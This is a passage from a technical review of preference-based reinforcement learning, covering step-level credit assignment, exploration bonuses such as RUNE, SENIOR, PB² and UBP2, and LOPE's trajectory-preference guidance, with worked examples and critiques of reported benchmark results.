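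The maze results are good evidence that the method can assign credit to single steps in long recorded trajectories, but they don't test exploration, because the agents never had to collect data.

### Sharing out the total by importance

Verma and Metcalf's method, Hindsight PRIOR, instead estimates each step's importance from the attention weights of a world model, a transformer trained to predict the next state from the preceding steps. These weights show how much the model relies on each earlier step. The method assumes that the steps that best predict what follows are also the ones that influenced the annotator.

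For each labelled segment, the method adds up the reward model's current scores to get a predicted total Ĝ, and divides this total among the steps according to their attention αₜ. The results serve as targets in a second loss:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}_t\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2$$

If the first attempt in the grid example has a predicted total of 2, and its four steps have attention of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the targets are 0.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The key now gets three times as much credit as the door.

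On simulated robot-arm tasks, Hindsight PRIOR reached 66% of the success rate of an agent trained on the true reward, and PEBBLE reached 56%. On walking and running tasks, Hindsight PRIOR earned 59% of that agent's return, and PEBBLE earned 48%. In one door-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR reached full success after about 350,000 steps instead of 550,000. Dividing the total evenly among the steps did about as well as PEBBLE, which suggests that the attention weights produced much of the gain. The agent learned nothing without the preference loss.

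The method has two weaknesses in a task like the grid. First, all the targets in a segment have the same sign as the segment's total. If the agent picks up the key and then wanders off, and the total is negative, the step that picks up the key may get the most negative target, which the preference loss then has to correct. Second, the world model learns only from what the agent has done. Until the agent has opened the door, the model has little data connecting the key with anything that happens there.

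### Scoring an action by what it gives up

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, change the quantity that the annotator is assumed to judge. They propose that people compare segments by regret, which here means the return that a segment's actions give up relative to the best possible behaviour. (The same word can also mean the return an agent loses over the whole of its learning.) When the outcome of every action is certain, and without discounting, the regret of a segment σ is

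$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

The part in brackets is the undiscounted version of what an annotator judging progress would assess. Subtracting it from V*(s₀), the best return available at the start, removes the advantage of a good starting position. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and one agent takes two steps towards a goal while another takes two steps away from it. Both segments have a return of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the second agent wastes two steps and needs two more to retrace them.

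Regret also differs between single steps in the grid long before the agent reaches the treasure. With γ at 0.99 and the treasure 60 steps away, a step in the right direction has no regret, standing still has a regret of about 1.1, and a step in the wrong direction has a regret of about 2.2. But a label depends only on each segment's total regret, so one comparison cannot show which step was the mistake.

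Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Preferences based on summed rewards are not always enough. For example, they cannot reveal a constant added to every step's reward. If the task ends at the goal, a large enough constant gives the agent more reward for avoiding the goal than for reaching it. The proof for regret assumes that the data include every possible pair of segments, and therefore cover states the agent has not yet found.

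Regret also predicted people's preferences in a small delivery game better than summed rewards did. The crucial assumption is that annotators can recognise good behaviour. This is plausible when they can see the whole map, but not when the key's location is hidden from both them and the agent. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm models their preferences using summed rewards. The network then learns how good each action is compared with the best one, and the algorithm mistakenly uses this as a reward.

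*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) adds a record of which policy produced each segment. Without it, Cho and colleagues argue, the learner can mistake the failures of a poor policy for bad luck in the environment. Their score for an action is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where Qᵖⁱ is the return that the policy π, which made the recording, can expect after the action. They show that this score can be written in terms of action probabilities alone, so the method needs no reward model. Training makes the preferred actions more likely and also draws the new policy towards the one that produced the preferred segment.

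Taken literally, the score can rank failed attempts in a sparse-reward task the opposite of how people usually would. If π never reaches the treasure, its expected return is zero everywhere (ignoring any bonus for random actions), so the score becomes −V*(s). A failed attempt near the treasure then scores lower than one in a far corner, because V*(s) is higher near the treasure.

The method had the highest success rate in 14 of 24 comparisons on six robot-arm tasks with fixed datasets. With data from policies of mixed quality and one comparison per segment, it picked an object from a bin in 84% of trials, while a method that first learned a reward model succeeded in 48%. On door opening it did worse (34% against 44%). The labels came from an agent that already solved each task every time, so someone had to solve the exploration problem beforehand. When the method gathered its own data from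 scratch, it did about as well as PEBBLE with under a tenth of the parameters.

### Step rewards for language-model agents

The same problem arises for language models that act over many turns. An agent may search a shop, open pages and compare products, then learn only at the end whether it bought the right item. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common approach, trains a model to make preferred outputs more likely without a separate reward model. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) notes that DPO on whole trajectories gives only coarse guidance over many turns.

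Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use it to produce rewards for single turns. Their method, iStar, repeats the following steps:

1. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program or another model judges the final results.
2. The method pairs better trajectories τ⁺ with worse ones τ⁻.
3. It trains a second language model, π_φ, on the pairs by minimising

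$$-\log \operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^-)}\right)$$

4. It rewards each turn by β log (π_φ / π_old), using the probabilities that the second model and the agent's previous version give to that turn's action.
5. It turns these rewards into an advantage for each turn, adds the advantage of the whole trajectory, and updates the agent.

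If the second model gives an action a probability of 30% and the old agent gave it 20%, the reward is 0.41β. If the second model gives it only 10%, the reward is −0.69β.

Liu and colleagues show that the objective in step 3 is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards summed over the turns. The objective therefore yields a reward for each turn, but the ambiguity from the key and the door remains, and only experiments can show whether the credit falls on the right turns.

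They tested the method on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot undo some mistakes. The agents started from 7-billion-parameter language models. The first four trained baselines in the table use only the final result. PRIME gives rewards for single tokens (fragments of words), and GiGPO compares actions the agent took in identical states.

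| Method | WebShop success (%) | VisualSokoban success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| PPO | 78.2 | not tested |
| GRPO | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| RLOO | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | not applicable |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

The results average the best validation score from each of three runs. iStar's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between runs, but its lead on VisualSokoban is clearer. On WebShop, iStar matched the final score of plain RLOO in about half the training. In a single-run comparison, rewarding turns rather than tokens raised WebShop success from 82% to 89%.

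A third test used open-ended conversations. A language model rated the agent's success at its social goals from 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues report gains of 14% and 48% in hard scenarios, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, or about 2% and 7%.

### When no attempt gets anywhere

On WebShop and VisualSokoban, iStar needs at least one trajectory with some success to form a pair. Before training, the agents already succeeded in 21.5% of attempts on WebShop and 14.1% on VisualSokoban. At a 21.5% success rate, eight attempts at a task include a success about 86% of the time. If the agent succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, eight attempts would include a success less than 0.1% of the time, and iStar would almost never have a pair to compare.

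Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this limit in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They trained language models to search for paths in a graph, using methods with denser rewards, incentives for diverse answers or better credit assignment. None worked if the model never produced a correct answer at the start. Adding easier examples to the training data worked without any change to the learning algorithm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes the same failure in a real training run, where the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because every attempt failed. It also suggests starting with easier tasks.

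People can at least rank failures, but credit still mainly helps the agent repeat what it has already done. In the earlier example with three milestones, perfect credit might make the agent repeat every milestone it has learned, but the agent would still need 100 episodes on average to find each new one by chance.

A reward model can sometimes extend credit to states slightly beyond those in the recordings. If it has learned to score each cell along a corridor higher than the last, it may also give a high score to the next cell, which the agent has never visited. But if no recording contains anything like an opened door, the model has no such basis for scoring the first one.

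## Exploration bonuses and diverse agents built on preference data

An exploration bonus gives the agent a reason to visit unfamiliar states even when nothing there has earned a reward yet. The learner computes the bonus itself and adds it to the score from the reward model:

$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \beta_t\, b(s,a)$$

Here b is the bonus and β_t is its weight at training step t. The weight often shrinks over time, so the agent eventually pursues only the task.

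*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes three common kinds of exploration bonus. Count-based bonuses are high in states the agent has seldom visited. A typical choice is 1/√n after n visits, which is 0.5 after 4 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. Curiosity bonuses are high where a network makes poor predictions, for example about the next state, because poor predictions suggest unfamiliar states. Entropy bonuses reward the agent for spreading its visits widely across states.

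All three can produce deep exploration because a newly reached state gets a larger bonus than the states leading to it, and the agent learns to value the whole route there. But they reward any novelty. In the 936-cell grid, a dead end that the agent has never entered gets as large a bonus as the cell with the key. Preference data might help the agent tell which unfamiliar states are worth visiting.

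### Varied behaviour before the first comparison

Clips of an untrained agent are hard to compare, and demonstrations are hard to obtain. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore starts with a period of exploration without any reward or comparisons.

During this period, the algorithm needs only the states that the agent has visited so far. For each new state, it finds the k-th nearest state in its store and pays the agent according to the distance:

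$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

The bonus is the natural logarithm of the distance to that neighbour, so it is 0 at 1 unit and −2.3 at 0.1 units. The algorithm then rescales the bonuses by their running standard deviation. Raising the sum of these logarithms roughly raises the entropy of the visited states, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits. This produces a policy that moves in varied ways and stored recordings from which to draw the first pairs.

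PEBBLE's other main component is relabelling, which means rescoring stored experience when the reward model changes. This matters because SAC reuses that experience many times. Suppose the reward model once gave standing at the door a score of 0.8, but gives it −0.2 after new comparisons. Without relabelling, the agent would keep learning to stand there from the old score. Relabelling also lets the agent learn from its initial exploration, which had no scores when it was collected.

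Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three walking and running tasks and six robot-arm tasks, with a scripted teacher and ten runs per task. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in the walking and running tasks. The 2017 method, which they reimplemented with PPO, didn't match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 comparisons. On a four-legged walker, relabelling improved the results substantially, and the initial exploration improved them further. The same exploration helped the 2017 method on two of the three tasks.

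They also acted as annotators, and taught the Hopper robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017. With 200 comparisons, they taught a two-legged walker to use both legs, whereas an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. They show these behaviours in videos and still frames but don't report success rates for them.

The initial exploration lasted 10,000 steps, which would be about 42 episodes in the grid. If the agent picks up the key in 1 episode out of 100, it has about a one in three chance of picking it up at least once in that time. The bonus should improve those odds, but it ends when the comparisons begin, and PEBBLE then relies on SAC's random actions to find anything new.

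### A bonus for disagreement between reward models

Liang and colleagues add a bonus that continues while the comparisons come in. Their method, RUNE, takes as input the reward models that PEBBLE already trains, usually three. They all learn from the same comparisons, but they start from different random weights and process the data in different batches. RUNE rewards the agent for the average of their scores plus a bonus for how much they disagree:

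$$r_{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s,a) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s,a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

The bonus is the standard deviation of the scores, multiplied by a weight that starts at β₀ = 0.05 and decays at a rate set by ρ. If the three models give a state 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the weighted bonus starts at about 0.016. Since all scores lie between −1 and 1, the weighted bonus can never exceed 0.06. It can therefore change which of two states with similar scores ranks higher, but it cannot outweigh a clear difference.

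RUNE gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where its reward models' predictions differ. This happens in states that few comparisons have covered. Once the agent has visited those states, people can compare trajectories that include them, and their answers improve the reward models. The bonus shrinks as the predictions converge. RUNE requires no additional networks, unlike curiosity bonuses, which need a model of the environment.

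The experiments used simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard benchmark. A scripted teacher made the comparisons, and each condition was run five times. Adding RUNE to PEBBLE raised the final success rate from 80% to 100% on closing a door and from 86% to 99% on closing a window, each with 500 comparisons, and from 64% to 80% on unlocking a door with 2,500. Adding it to a PPO-based method raised success on pressing a button from 35% to 51% with 10,000 comparisons.

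These gains all go in the same direction, but some may depend on very few runs. PEBBLE's 80% on closing a door has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. There is broader evidence that exploration helps in general. Liang and colleagues also added an entropy bonus and two curiosity bonuses to PEBBLE, and all three made it learn faster, although RUNE learned fastest. On opening a door, RUNE's reward models came closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's, as one would expect if RUNE's bonus leads to better comparisons.

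However, the bonus reflects uncertainty about how good a state is, not about how to reach it. Suppose all three models give an open door a high score, although the agent has opened it only once, by luck. The high score encourages the agent to open the door again, but because the models' scores agree, the agent gets no bonus for trying actions that might open it. If the scores differ for a corner that is easy to reach, the agent gets a bonus for going there, even though it can already get there reliably.

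Three networks trained on the same data can also extrapolate to the same wrong score in a room that no comparison has covered. RUNE would then give the agent little bonus for exploring that room.

### A bonus for states that the agent has neglected

SENIOR, the robot-manipulation method of Ni and colleagues, uses preference data more directly. Besides choosing pairs that are easy to compare, it gives the agent a bonus for visiting places that appear often in the labelled segments but rarely in its general experience. SENIOR computes this bonus from two samples of gripper positions, one from the labelled segments and one from the agent's stored experience.

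For each sample, the algorithm estimates a density by placing a small bell curve on every recorded position and adding the curves up. It then divides one density by the other and rescales the ratio to lie between 0 and 1:

$$g(p) = \frac{f_{\text{pref}}(p)}{f_{\text{visit}}(p)}, \qquad b(p) = \frac{g(p) - g_{\min}}{g_{\max} - g_{\min}}$$

Here p is a gripper position, and g_min and g_max are the smallest and largest ratios in a separate store of recent experience. The total reward is the learned score plus β_t b(p), where β_t starts at 0.1 and decays by the same formula as in RUNE.

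The following example compares a position at a door's lock with one above the empty table. The smallest ratio in the store is 0.2, the largest is 10.2, and ρ is 0.001.

| | At the lock | Above the table |
|---|---|---|
| Density in the preference data | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Density in the agent's visits | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ratio | 6 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled bonus | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Score from the reward model | 0.40 | 0.43 |
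| Total at the start (weight 0.1) | 0.458 | 0.433 |
| Total after 1,000 steps (weight 0.037) | 0.421 | 0.431 |

At the start, the bonus makes the lock more rewarding than the table, although the reward model scores the lock slightly lower. After 1,000 steps, the weight has fallen by almost two thirds and the table is more rewarding. By then, new comparisons should have corrected the reward model if the lock is the better place. The bonus also falls as the agent visits the lock more often. If the visit density there rose to 0.6 and the extremes stayed the same, the ratio would drop to 1 and the rescaled bonus to 0.08.

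As written, the preference density formula from Ni and colleagues measures how often the algorithm asked about a place rather than how much the annotator liked it. The preference dataset stores both segments of every pair, and the formula has no term for which one the annotator preferred. Ni and colleagues describe high-density places as ones that people favour, but the learned score still has to distinguish good places from bad ones.

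A more basic limit is that a place can have a high preference density only if the agent has been there or very close by, so the bonus mostly leads the agent back to neglected places. This could help in the grid, where an agent that has found the key once needs to find it again. However, the bonus depends only on position, so a corridor would give the same bonus whether or not the agent was carrying the key.

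### SENIOR in simulation and on a robot

Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks: locking, unlocking and opening a door, opening and closing a window, and pressing a handle. A scripted teacher compared segments using Meta-World's reward. It answered 1,000 questions each for door opening and door unlocking, and 250 for each of the other tasks. They did five runs per task, and each evaluation covered ten episodes.

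They built separate versions of SENIOR and RUNE on PEBBLE and on Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting value estimates fit the comparisons. The table gives average success over the six tasks.

| Method | After 500,000 steps (%) | After one million steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SENIOR with MRN | 88 | 97 |
| SENIOR with PEBBLE | 76 | 86 |
| RUNE with MRN | 59 | 70 |
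| RUNE with PEBBLE | 56 | 60 |
| MRN | 50 | 54 |
| PEBBLE | 48 | 53 |
| QPA | 45 | 53 |

The bonus accounts for only part of SENIOR's large lead, since SENIOR also chooses its comparisons differently. When Ni and colleagues removed either component from the MRN version, it did worse than with both but still better than MRN alone. The choice of pairs contributed most on the door-locking task, while the bonus did especially well on the handle-pressing task.

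RUNE did worse here than in its own paper, probably because it had fewer comparisons. It fell from 99% with 500 comparisons to 80% with 250 on closing a window, and from 100% with 2,000 to 60% with 1,000 on opening a door. SENIOR's advantage therefore appears in a setting with few labels. Its MRN version came close to 100% on locking a door with 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed at least 1,000.

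Maps of the robot's movements give some support for the intended mechanism. In the door-locking task, SENIOR's bonus had concentrated exploration around the lock by 200,000 steps, while RUNE's exploration showed no clear focus there. However, the maps cover only one task, and the robot could already reach the area around the lock.

The researchers also used a real robot arm to open and close a door and a box. They first retrained every method in a simulation adapted to the real equipment, then took the policy from each method's best run and tried it 20 times on the arm without further training. SENIOR opened the door in 85% of attempts, compared with 55% for the best of the other methods on that task. It opened the box in 90%, compared with 55%, and closed the box in 60%, compared with 35%. On closing the door, SENIOR and the best of the other methods both succeeded every time. These results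 are encouraging evidence that the policies can work with real sensors and objects, but they don't show how well SENIOR explores on a real robot, because all the exploration took place in simulation.

### Several agents with different habits

PB², the method of Driss and colleagues, trains several agents at once, usually three, so that their behaviour covers more ground. All of them learn from a single reward model. One agent, the anchor, maximises only its scores. The others also receive a bonus for being recognisable, which comes from a discriminator, a network that sees a state and guesses which agent produced it. Agent i is trained to maximise

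$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[R_i \ge \alpha R_{\text{anchor}}\big] \cdot \log q(i \mid s)$$

where q(i | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to agent i, and R is an agent's predicted return. The factor 𝟙 is 1 if agent i's return is at least α times the anchor's, and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.9, an agent gets the bonus only if its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's.

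If the discriminator cannot distinguish three agents, it gives each a probability of one third, and the logarithm is −1.1. If it gives a probability of 0.9 that a state belongs to agent 2, the logarithm for that agent is −0.1. With λ at 0.25, its setting for walking and running tasks, being recognisable raises an agent's bonus by about 0.25 per step before the algorithm rescales it. The bonus leads the agents to visit different states, which makes segments from different agents easier for an annotator to tell apart.

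After each round of comparisons, PB² copies the anchor's networks to the other agents and turns off the diversity bonus, typically for 5,000 steps. All the agents can then adapt to the new reward model before they separate again. In a maze experiment, one of the three agents found a better route after 12 comparisons. By 16 comparisons, the shared reward model had learned to give that route a higher reward, and all three agents followed it.

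Driss and colleagues measured the effect using very few comparisons in an open arena and a maze, with five runs each. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

| Task | Comparisons | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 |
| Open arena | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 |
| Open arena | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 |
| Open arena | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 |
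| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 |

PB² leads in six of the eight rows, but it comes second in the arena with ten comparisons and last in the maze with eight. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The maze result with 20 comparisons is among the clearer ones, since the standard deviations are 29 for PB² and 14 for QPA.

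The gains were larger with an unreliable teacher. The experiments used four walking and running tasks, with ten runs each. The scripted teacher answered at random whenever the returns of two segments were within a set percentage of each other. With a perfect teacher, PB² and QPA performed about equally. When that percentage was 10%, PB² reached a return of about 750 on a walking task, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Segments from different agents are less likely to have nearly equal returns, so fewer of the answers are random.

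The same paper provides evidence against relying on differences between reward models. In one comparison, each agent had its own reward model and no diversity bonus. The models soon became so similar that the agents behaved much like a single QPA agent. This is a problem for RUNE too, because its bonus depends on disagreement between models reflecting real uncertainty about the annotator's preferences.

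PB²'s main safeguard, which withholds an agent's bonus if its predicted return falls below 90% of the anchor's, can also discourage useful exploration. If the reward model wrongly gives its highest scores for waiting at the locked door, an agent that leaves to fetch the key will probably fall below the threshold and lose its bonus. The rule is also awkward when returns are negative. If the anchor's return is −100, the threshold is −90, so an agent that matches the anchor doesn't qualify.

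### Planning to reduce several kinds of uncertainty

The bonuses described so far affect what the agent learns from experience. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) instead uses bonuses to choose actions directly. It is model-based, meaning the agent learns to predict what its actions will do and compares plans by simulating them. Several networks predict the next state, several more score states and actions, and others estimate the value of what comes after the plan ends.

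At every step, the planner samples 512 possible action sequences, each 7 or 11 steps long, and improves them over six rounds. It looks for the sequences with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(\mu_r + \lambda_r \sigma_r + \lambda_d \sigma_d\big) + \gamma^H \big(\mu_q + \lambda_q \sigma_q\big)$$

Here H is the length of the plan, μ_r is the average predicted reward, and μ_q is the average estimated value after the plan ends. The σ terms measure how much the networks disagree about the reward (σ_r), the next state (σ_d) and the value after the plan ends (σ_q). The algorithm adjusts their weights λ automatically. The agent takes only the first action of its plan, then plans again. Once the comparisons run out, it switches to an ordinary policy with no bonus for uncertainty.

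σ_d addresses the problem with the door in RUNE. If all the reward models give an open door a similarly high reward, but the networks predict different outcomes when the agent pushes it, UBP2 gives the agent a bonus for pushing. Nabail and colleagues tested how much each term contributes on ten Meta-World tasks. Their figures average success over all of training, so both faster learning and a better final policy raise them.

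| Version of UBP2 | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1 |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5 |
| Without value uncertainty | 74.3 |
| Without uncertainty about the next state | 69.8 |
| Without its method of choosing comparisons | 69.3 |
| Without any of these | 62.6 |

Removing uncertainty about the next state lowered performance by 6.3 points, ten times as much as removing uncertainty about the reward. This suggests that learning what actions do mattered more for exploration on these tasks than learning what the teacher wanted. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the reduced versions had five runs per task and results differed widely between tasks. On the door-opening task, for example, removing reward uncertainty raised performance from 70.7% to 84.5%.

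The choice of comparisons contributed even more, although its formula is puzzling. UBP2 scores each pair of segments by adding the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities that its reward models give to the first segment winning. A pair that all the models rate at 99% therefore scores 0.99, while a pair with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points scores only 0.80, even though its label would probably be more informative.

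Across the same ten tasks, RUNE averaged 60.8% and MRN 61.6%. The stripped-down version of UBP2 did barely better than either, so planning with a model was not enough by itself to produce a large gain. The full method's lead was greatest on harder tasks. It averaged 77.7% on opening a drawer, compared with 35.9% for RUNE, and 29.9% on using a hammer, compared with 4.6%. SENIOR was not part of the comparison, and its 97% cannot be compared with these averages because it is a final success rate.

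Planning did worse than model-free methods on a running task when the agent had to learn from images. Longer plans didn't always help either. Extending them from 7 to 11 steps lowered average success on sweeping an object into a hole from 36.4% to 15.0%. In the grid, where the key might be 60 steps from the treasure, even an 11-step plan would cover only a small part of the route, and the agent would have to rely on value estimates for the rest.

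Nabail and colleagues also prove an upper bound on regret, the total return that the agent loses while learning. Regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero, if the models estimate their own uncertainty reliably, the planner always finds the best plan, and the total error in the value estimates also grows slowly. The proof uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method with exact formulas for uncertainty, but the experiments use neural networks, which don't guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates. The proof also doesn't include a derivation of how errors in learning from comparisons add to the regret.

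### When comparisons show no progress

In the benchmark experiments with these five methods, the scripted teacher compared segments by a dense reward. Meta-World's rewards increase as the gripper approaches an object and moves it towards its target. In the open arena of Driss and colleagues, the reward is the negative distance to the goal. For their maze, where heading straight for the goal would run the agent into walls, they used a hand-made reward that increases along the correct route. The teacher could therefore prefer one failed attempt to another, and the preferred one usually showed the agent which way to go.

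If the teacher in the grid recognised only the treasure, every early pair would be a tie, and each of RUNE's reward models would learn a constant score. The constants might differ, but the models' disagreement would be the same everywhere, so the bonus would not steer the agent anywhere in particular. SENIOR's bonus would lead the agent back to whatever places had happened to appear in earlier queries.

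PEBBLE's initial exploration, PB²'s diversity bonus and UBP2's uncertainty about the next state don't depend directly on the labels, so they could still encourage the agent to explore, but preferences wouldn't guide that exploration. The published results don't show whether it would be enough for the agent to find a key, a door and a treasure in the right order.

An annotator who recognises the key could provide the missing guidance, but the human trials with PEBBLE didn't test this. In those trials, people taught movements such as backflips and waving a leg, where partial progress is visible in a one-second clip. A more informative experiment would run these methods on the grid task with two kinds of teacher, one that recognises only the treasure and one that also recognises the key and the open door, and count the episodes before the first success.

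## Pulling the policy toward preferred trajectories

Once an agent has picked up the key, it has a recording of a route to it. LOPE (Learning Online with trajectory Preference guidance), by Wang and colleagues, stores the recorded trajectories that the annotator ranks highest and trains the policy to visit the same states. It uses no reward model or novelty bonus. A policy that regularly repeats its best attempt so far gets many more chances to find the next milestone, which is why the earlier calculation with the key, the door and the treasure came to about 300 episodes instead of a million.

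### One iteration of LOPE

Wang and colleagues posted the method in July 2024 and revised the paper in November 2025. The revised abstract describes the same two-step update and distance as the original. In the 2024 version, each iteration runs as follows.

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy π_k.
2. The reward step changes the policy to increase the return from the environment's own sparse reward. This is an ordinary TRPO or PPO update, and its result is π_{k+½}.
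3. The guidance step moves the policy closer to the preferred set, and its result is π_{k+1}.
4. The annotator compares the new trajectories with those in the preferred set, and the algorithm keeps the best eight.

The algorithm alternates between the reward step and the guidance step several times on the same batch. The guidance step looks for

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[d(\tau, v)\big]\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_{k+\frac12}) \le \delta$$

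where τ is a trajectory of the agent, v is one from the preferred set 𝒫, and d is the distance between them.

Until the agent first reaches the treasure, only the guidance step can give it useful direction. After that, the reward step helps it succeed again.

Each step has its own trust region, so there is no need to choose a weight for the preferences relative to the reward. But both steps may move the policy equally far, so the guidance step can undo what the reward step gained. This does no harm while the preferred trajectories are better than the policy's usual behaviour, but it could slow learning later. If the agent discovers a shortcut, the new trajectory takes one of the eight places, and the guidance step still pulls mostly toward the seven longer routes until the agent has repeated the shortcut often enough to replace them.

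In LOPE, the agent finds new states only through random variation in its actions, while the guidance step keeps it near the best places it has reached. Each preferred trajectory is a whole episode, including everything the agent did after its last milestone. If the agent picks up the key at step 60 of 240 and never finds the door, three quarters of the trajectory is wandering with the key, and the guidance step pulls the agent toward repeating that too. This may do little harm, because the agent will have wandered differently in each of eight stored trajectories, and together they pull it toward the whole area they cover. Storing only the part up to the last milestone would leave the agent free to explore from there.

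### What the policy learns without a reward model

Wang and colleagues drop the reward model because they see it as an information bottleneck. In the standard loop, the annotator's choices affect the policy only through a single number for each state and action. They argue that this loses useful information, such as where the agent was. LOPE instead compares the agent's states directly with those in the preferred trajectories, and it needs no networks beyond the usual ones for the policy and its value estimates.

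The argument is only partly convincing. LOPE's guidance step also gives the policy one number per step, so that cannot be the bottleneck. A reward model can also use the agent's position, since it takes the state as input. The practical difference is how many labels each approach needs. A reward model needs enough comparisons to learn that the cells between the key and the door are worth visiting, while LOPE assumes this of every state in a top-eight trajectory.

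That assumption saves a great deal of labelling when it is roughly right, but when it is wrong the policy copies the mistakes. For example, an agent that spent 30 steps in a dead end before finding the key will learn to visit the dead end as well. LOPE also discards information that a reward model would keep. Rejected trajectories have no further influence, so the policy learns nothing about what to avoid, and all eight preferred trajectories count equally, regardless of how they rank against each other.

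### Measuring the distance between two trajectories

LOPE measures distance by the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how two trajectories divide their time between states:

$$d(\tau, v) = \mathbb{E}\big[k(s_\tau, s'_\tau)\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(s_\tau, s_v)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(s_v, s'_v)\big]$$

The kernel k measures the similarity of two states. The first term is the average similarity between two states drawn at random from τ, the last term is the same average for v, and the middle term compares states from τ with states from v. If both trajectories spend the same share of their time in each state, the terms cancel and the distance is zero.

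A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−x²/2w²), where x is the separation between two states and w is the kernel's width. It equals 1 for identical states and approaches 0 for distant ones. In the simplest case, each trajectory consists of a single state. The first and last terms are then 1, and the distance is

$$d = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

| Separation | Distance, width 1 | Distance, width 5 | Distance, width 20 |
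|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.79 |

These numbers are relevant to a claim by Wang and colleagues about LOGO, a method that guides online learning with demonstrations from an imperfect policy. LOGO uses KL divergence to measure the gap between the agent and the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues point out that KL divergence becomes meaningless when the agent and the demonstrator never do the same things. They say that MMD overcomes the resulting vanishing gradients, which leave the policy without a direction in which to improve.

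MMD has an advantage over the KL divergence when comparing two single states. The KL divergence is infinite at any separation above zero, so it does not distinguish a separation of 1 from a separation of 2, whereas MMD with a kernel of width 1 is 0.79 at the first and 1.73 at the second. But at a separation of 5, MMD is already within 0.00001 of its maximum, so moving from 6 units away to 5 lowers it by less than 0.00001. LOPE uses the distance as a reward rather than differentiating it, but it still needs the agent's trajectories to have noticeably different distances, so the problem of vanishing gradients returns a few kernel widths away.

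A wider kernel can guide the agent from farther away but is less precise up close. With a width of 20, moving one unit closer lowers the kernel distance by 0.06 when starting 20 units away, but by only 0.0025 when starting 1 unit away. In a grid of 26 by 36 cells, such a kernel could guide the agent from almost anywhere, yet it would barely distinguish the two sides of a locked door. Adding up the distances for several widths would guide the agent both from far away and up close. The table of settings for the 2024 experiments lists neither a kernel nor a width, so the claim about vanishing gradients is hard to assess on those tasks.

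### Progress along a route

Whole trajectories are less prone to flattening than single states because the agent's trajectories and the preferred ones usually start in the same place. For example, a preferred trajectory might visit 100 different cells once each, with a kernel so narrow that it equals 1 for two states in the same cell and 0 otherwise.

| What the agent does with its 100 steps | Squared MMD |
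|---|---|
| Follows the whole route | 0 |
| Follows the first 50 cells, then visits 50 cells elsewhere | 0.010 |
| Visits 100 cells elsewhere | 0.020 |
| Follows the first 50 cells, then waits at the last of them | 0.255 |

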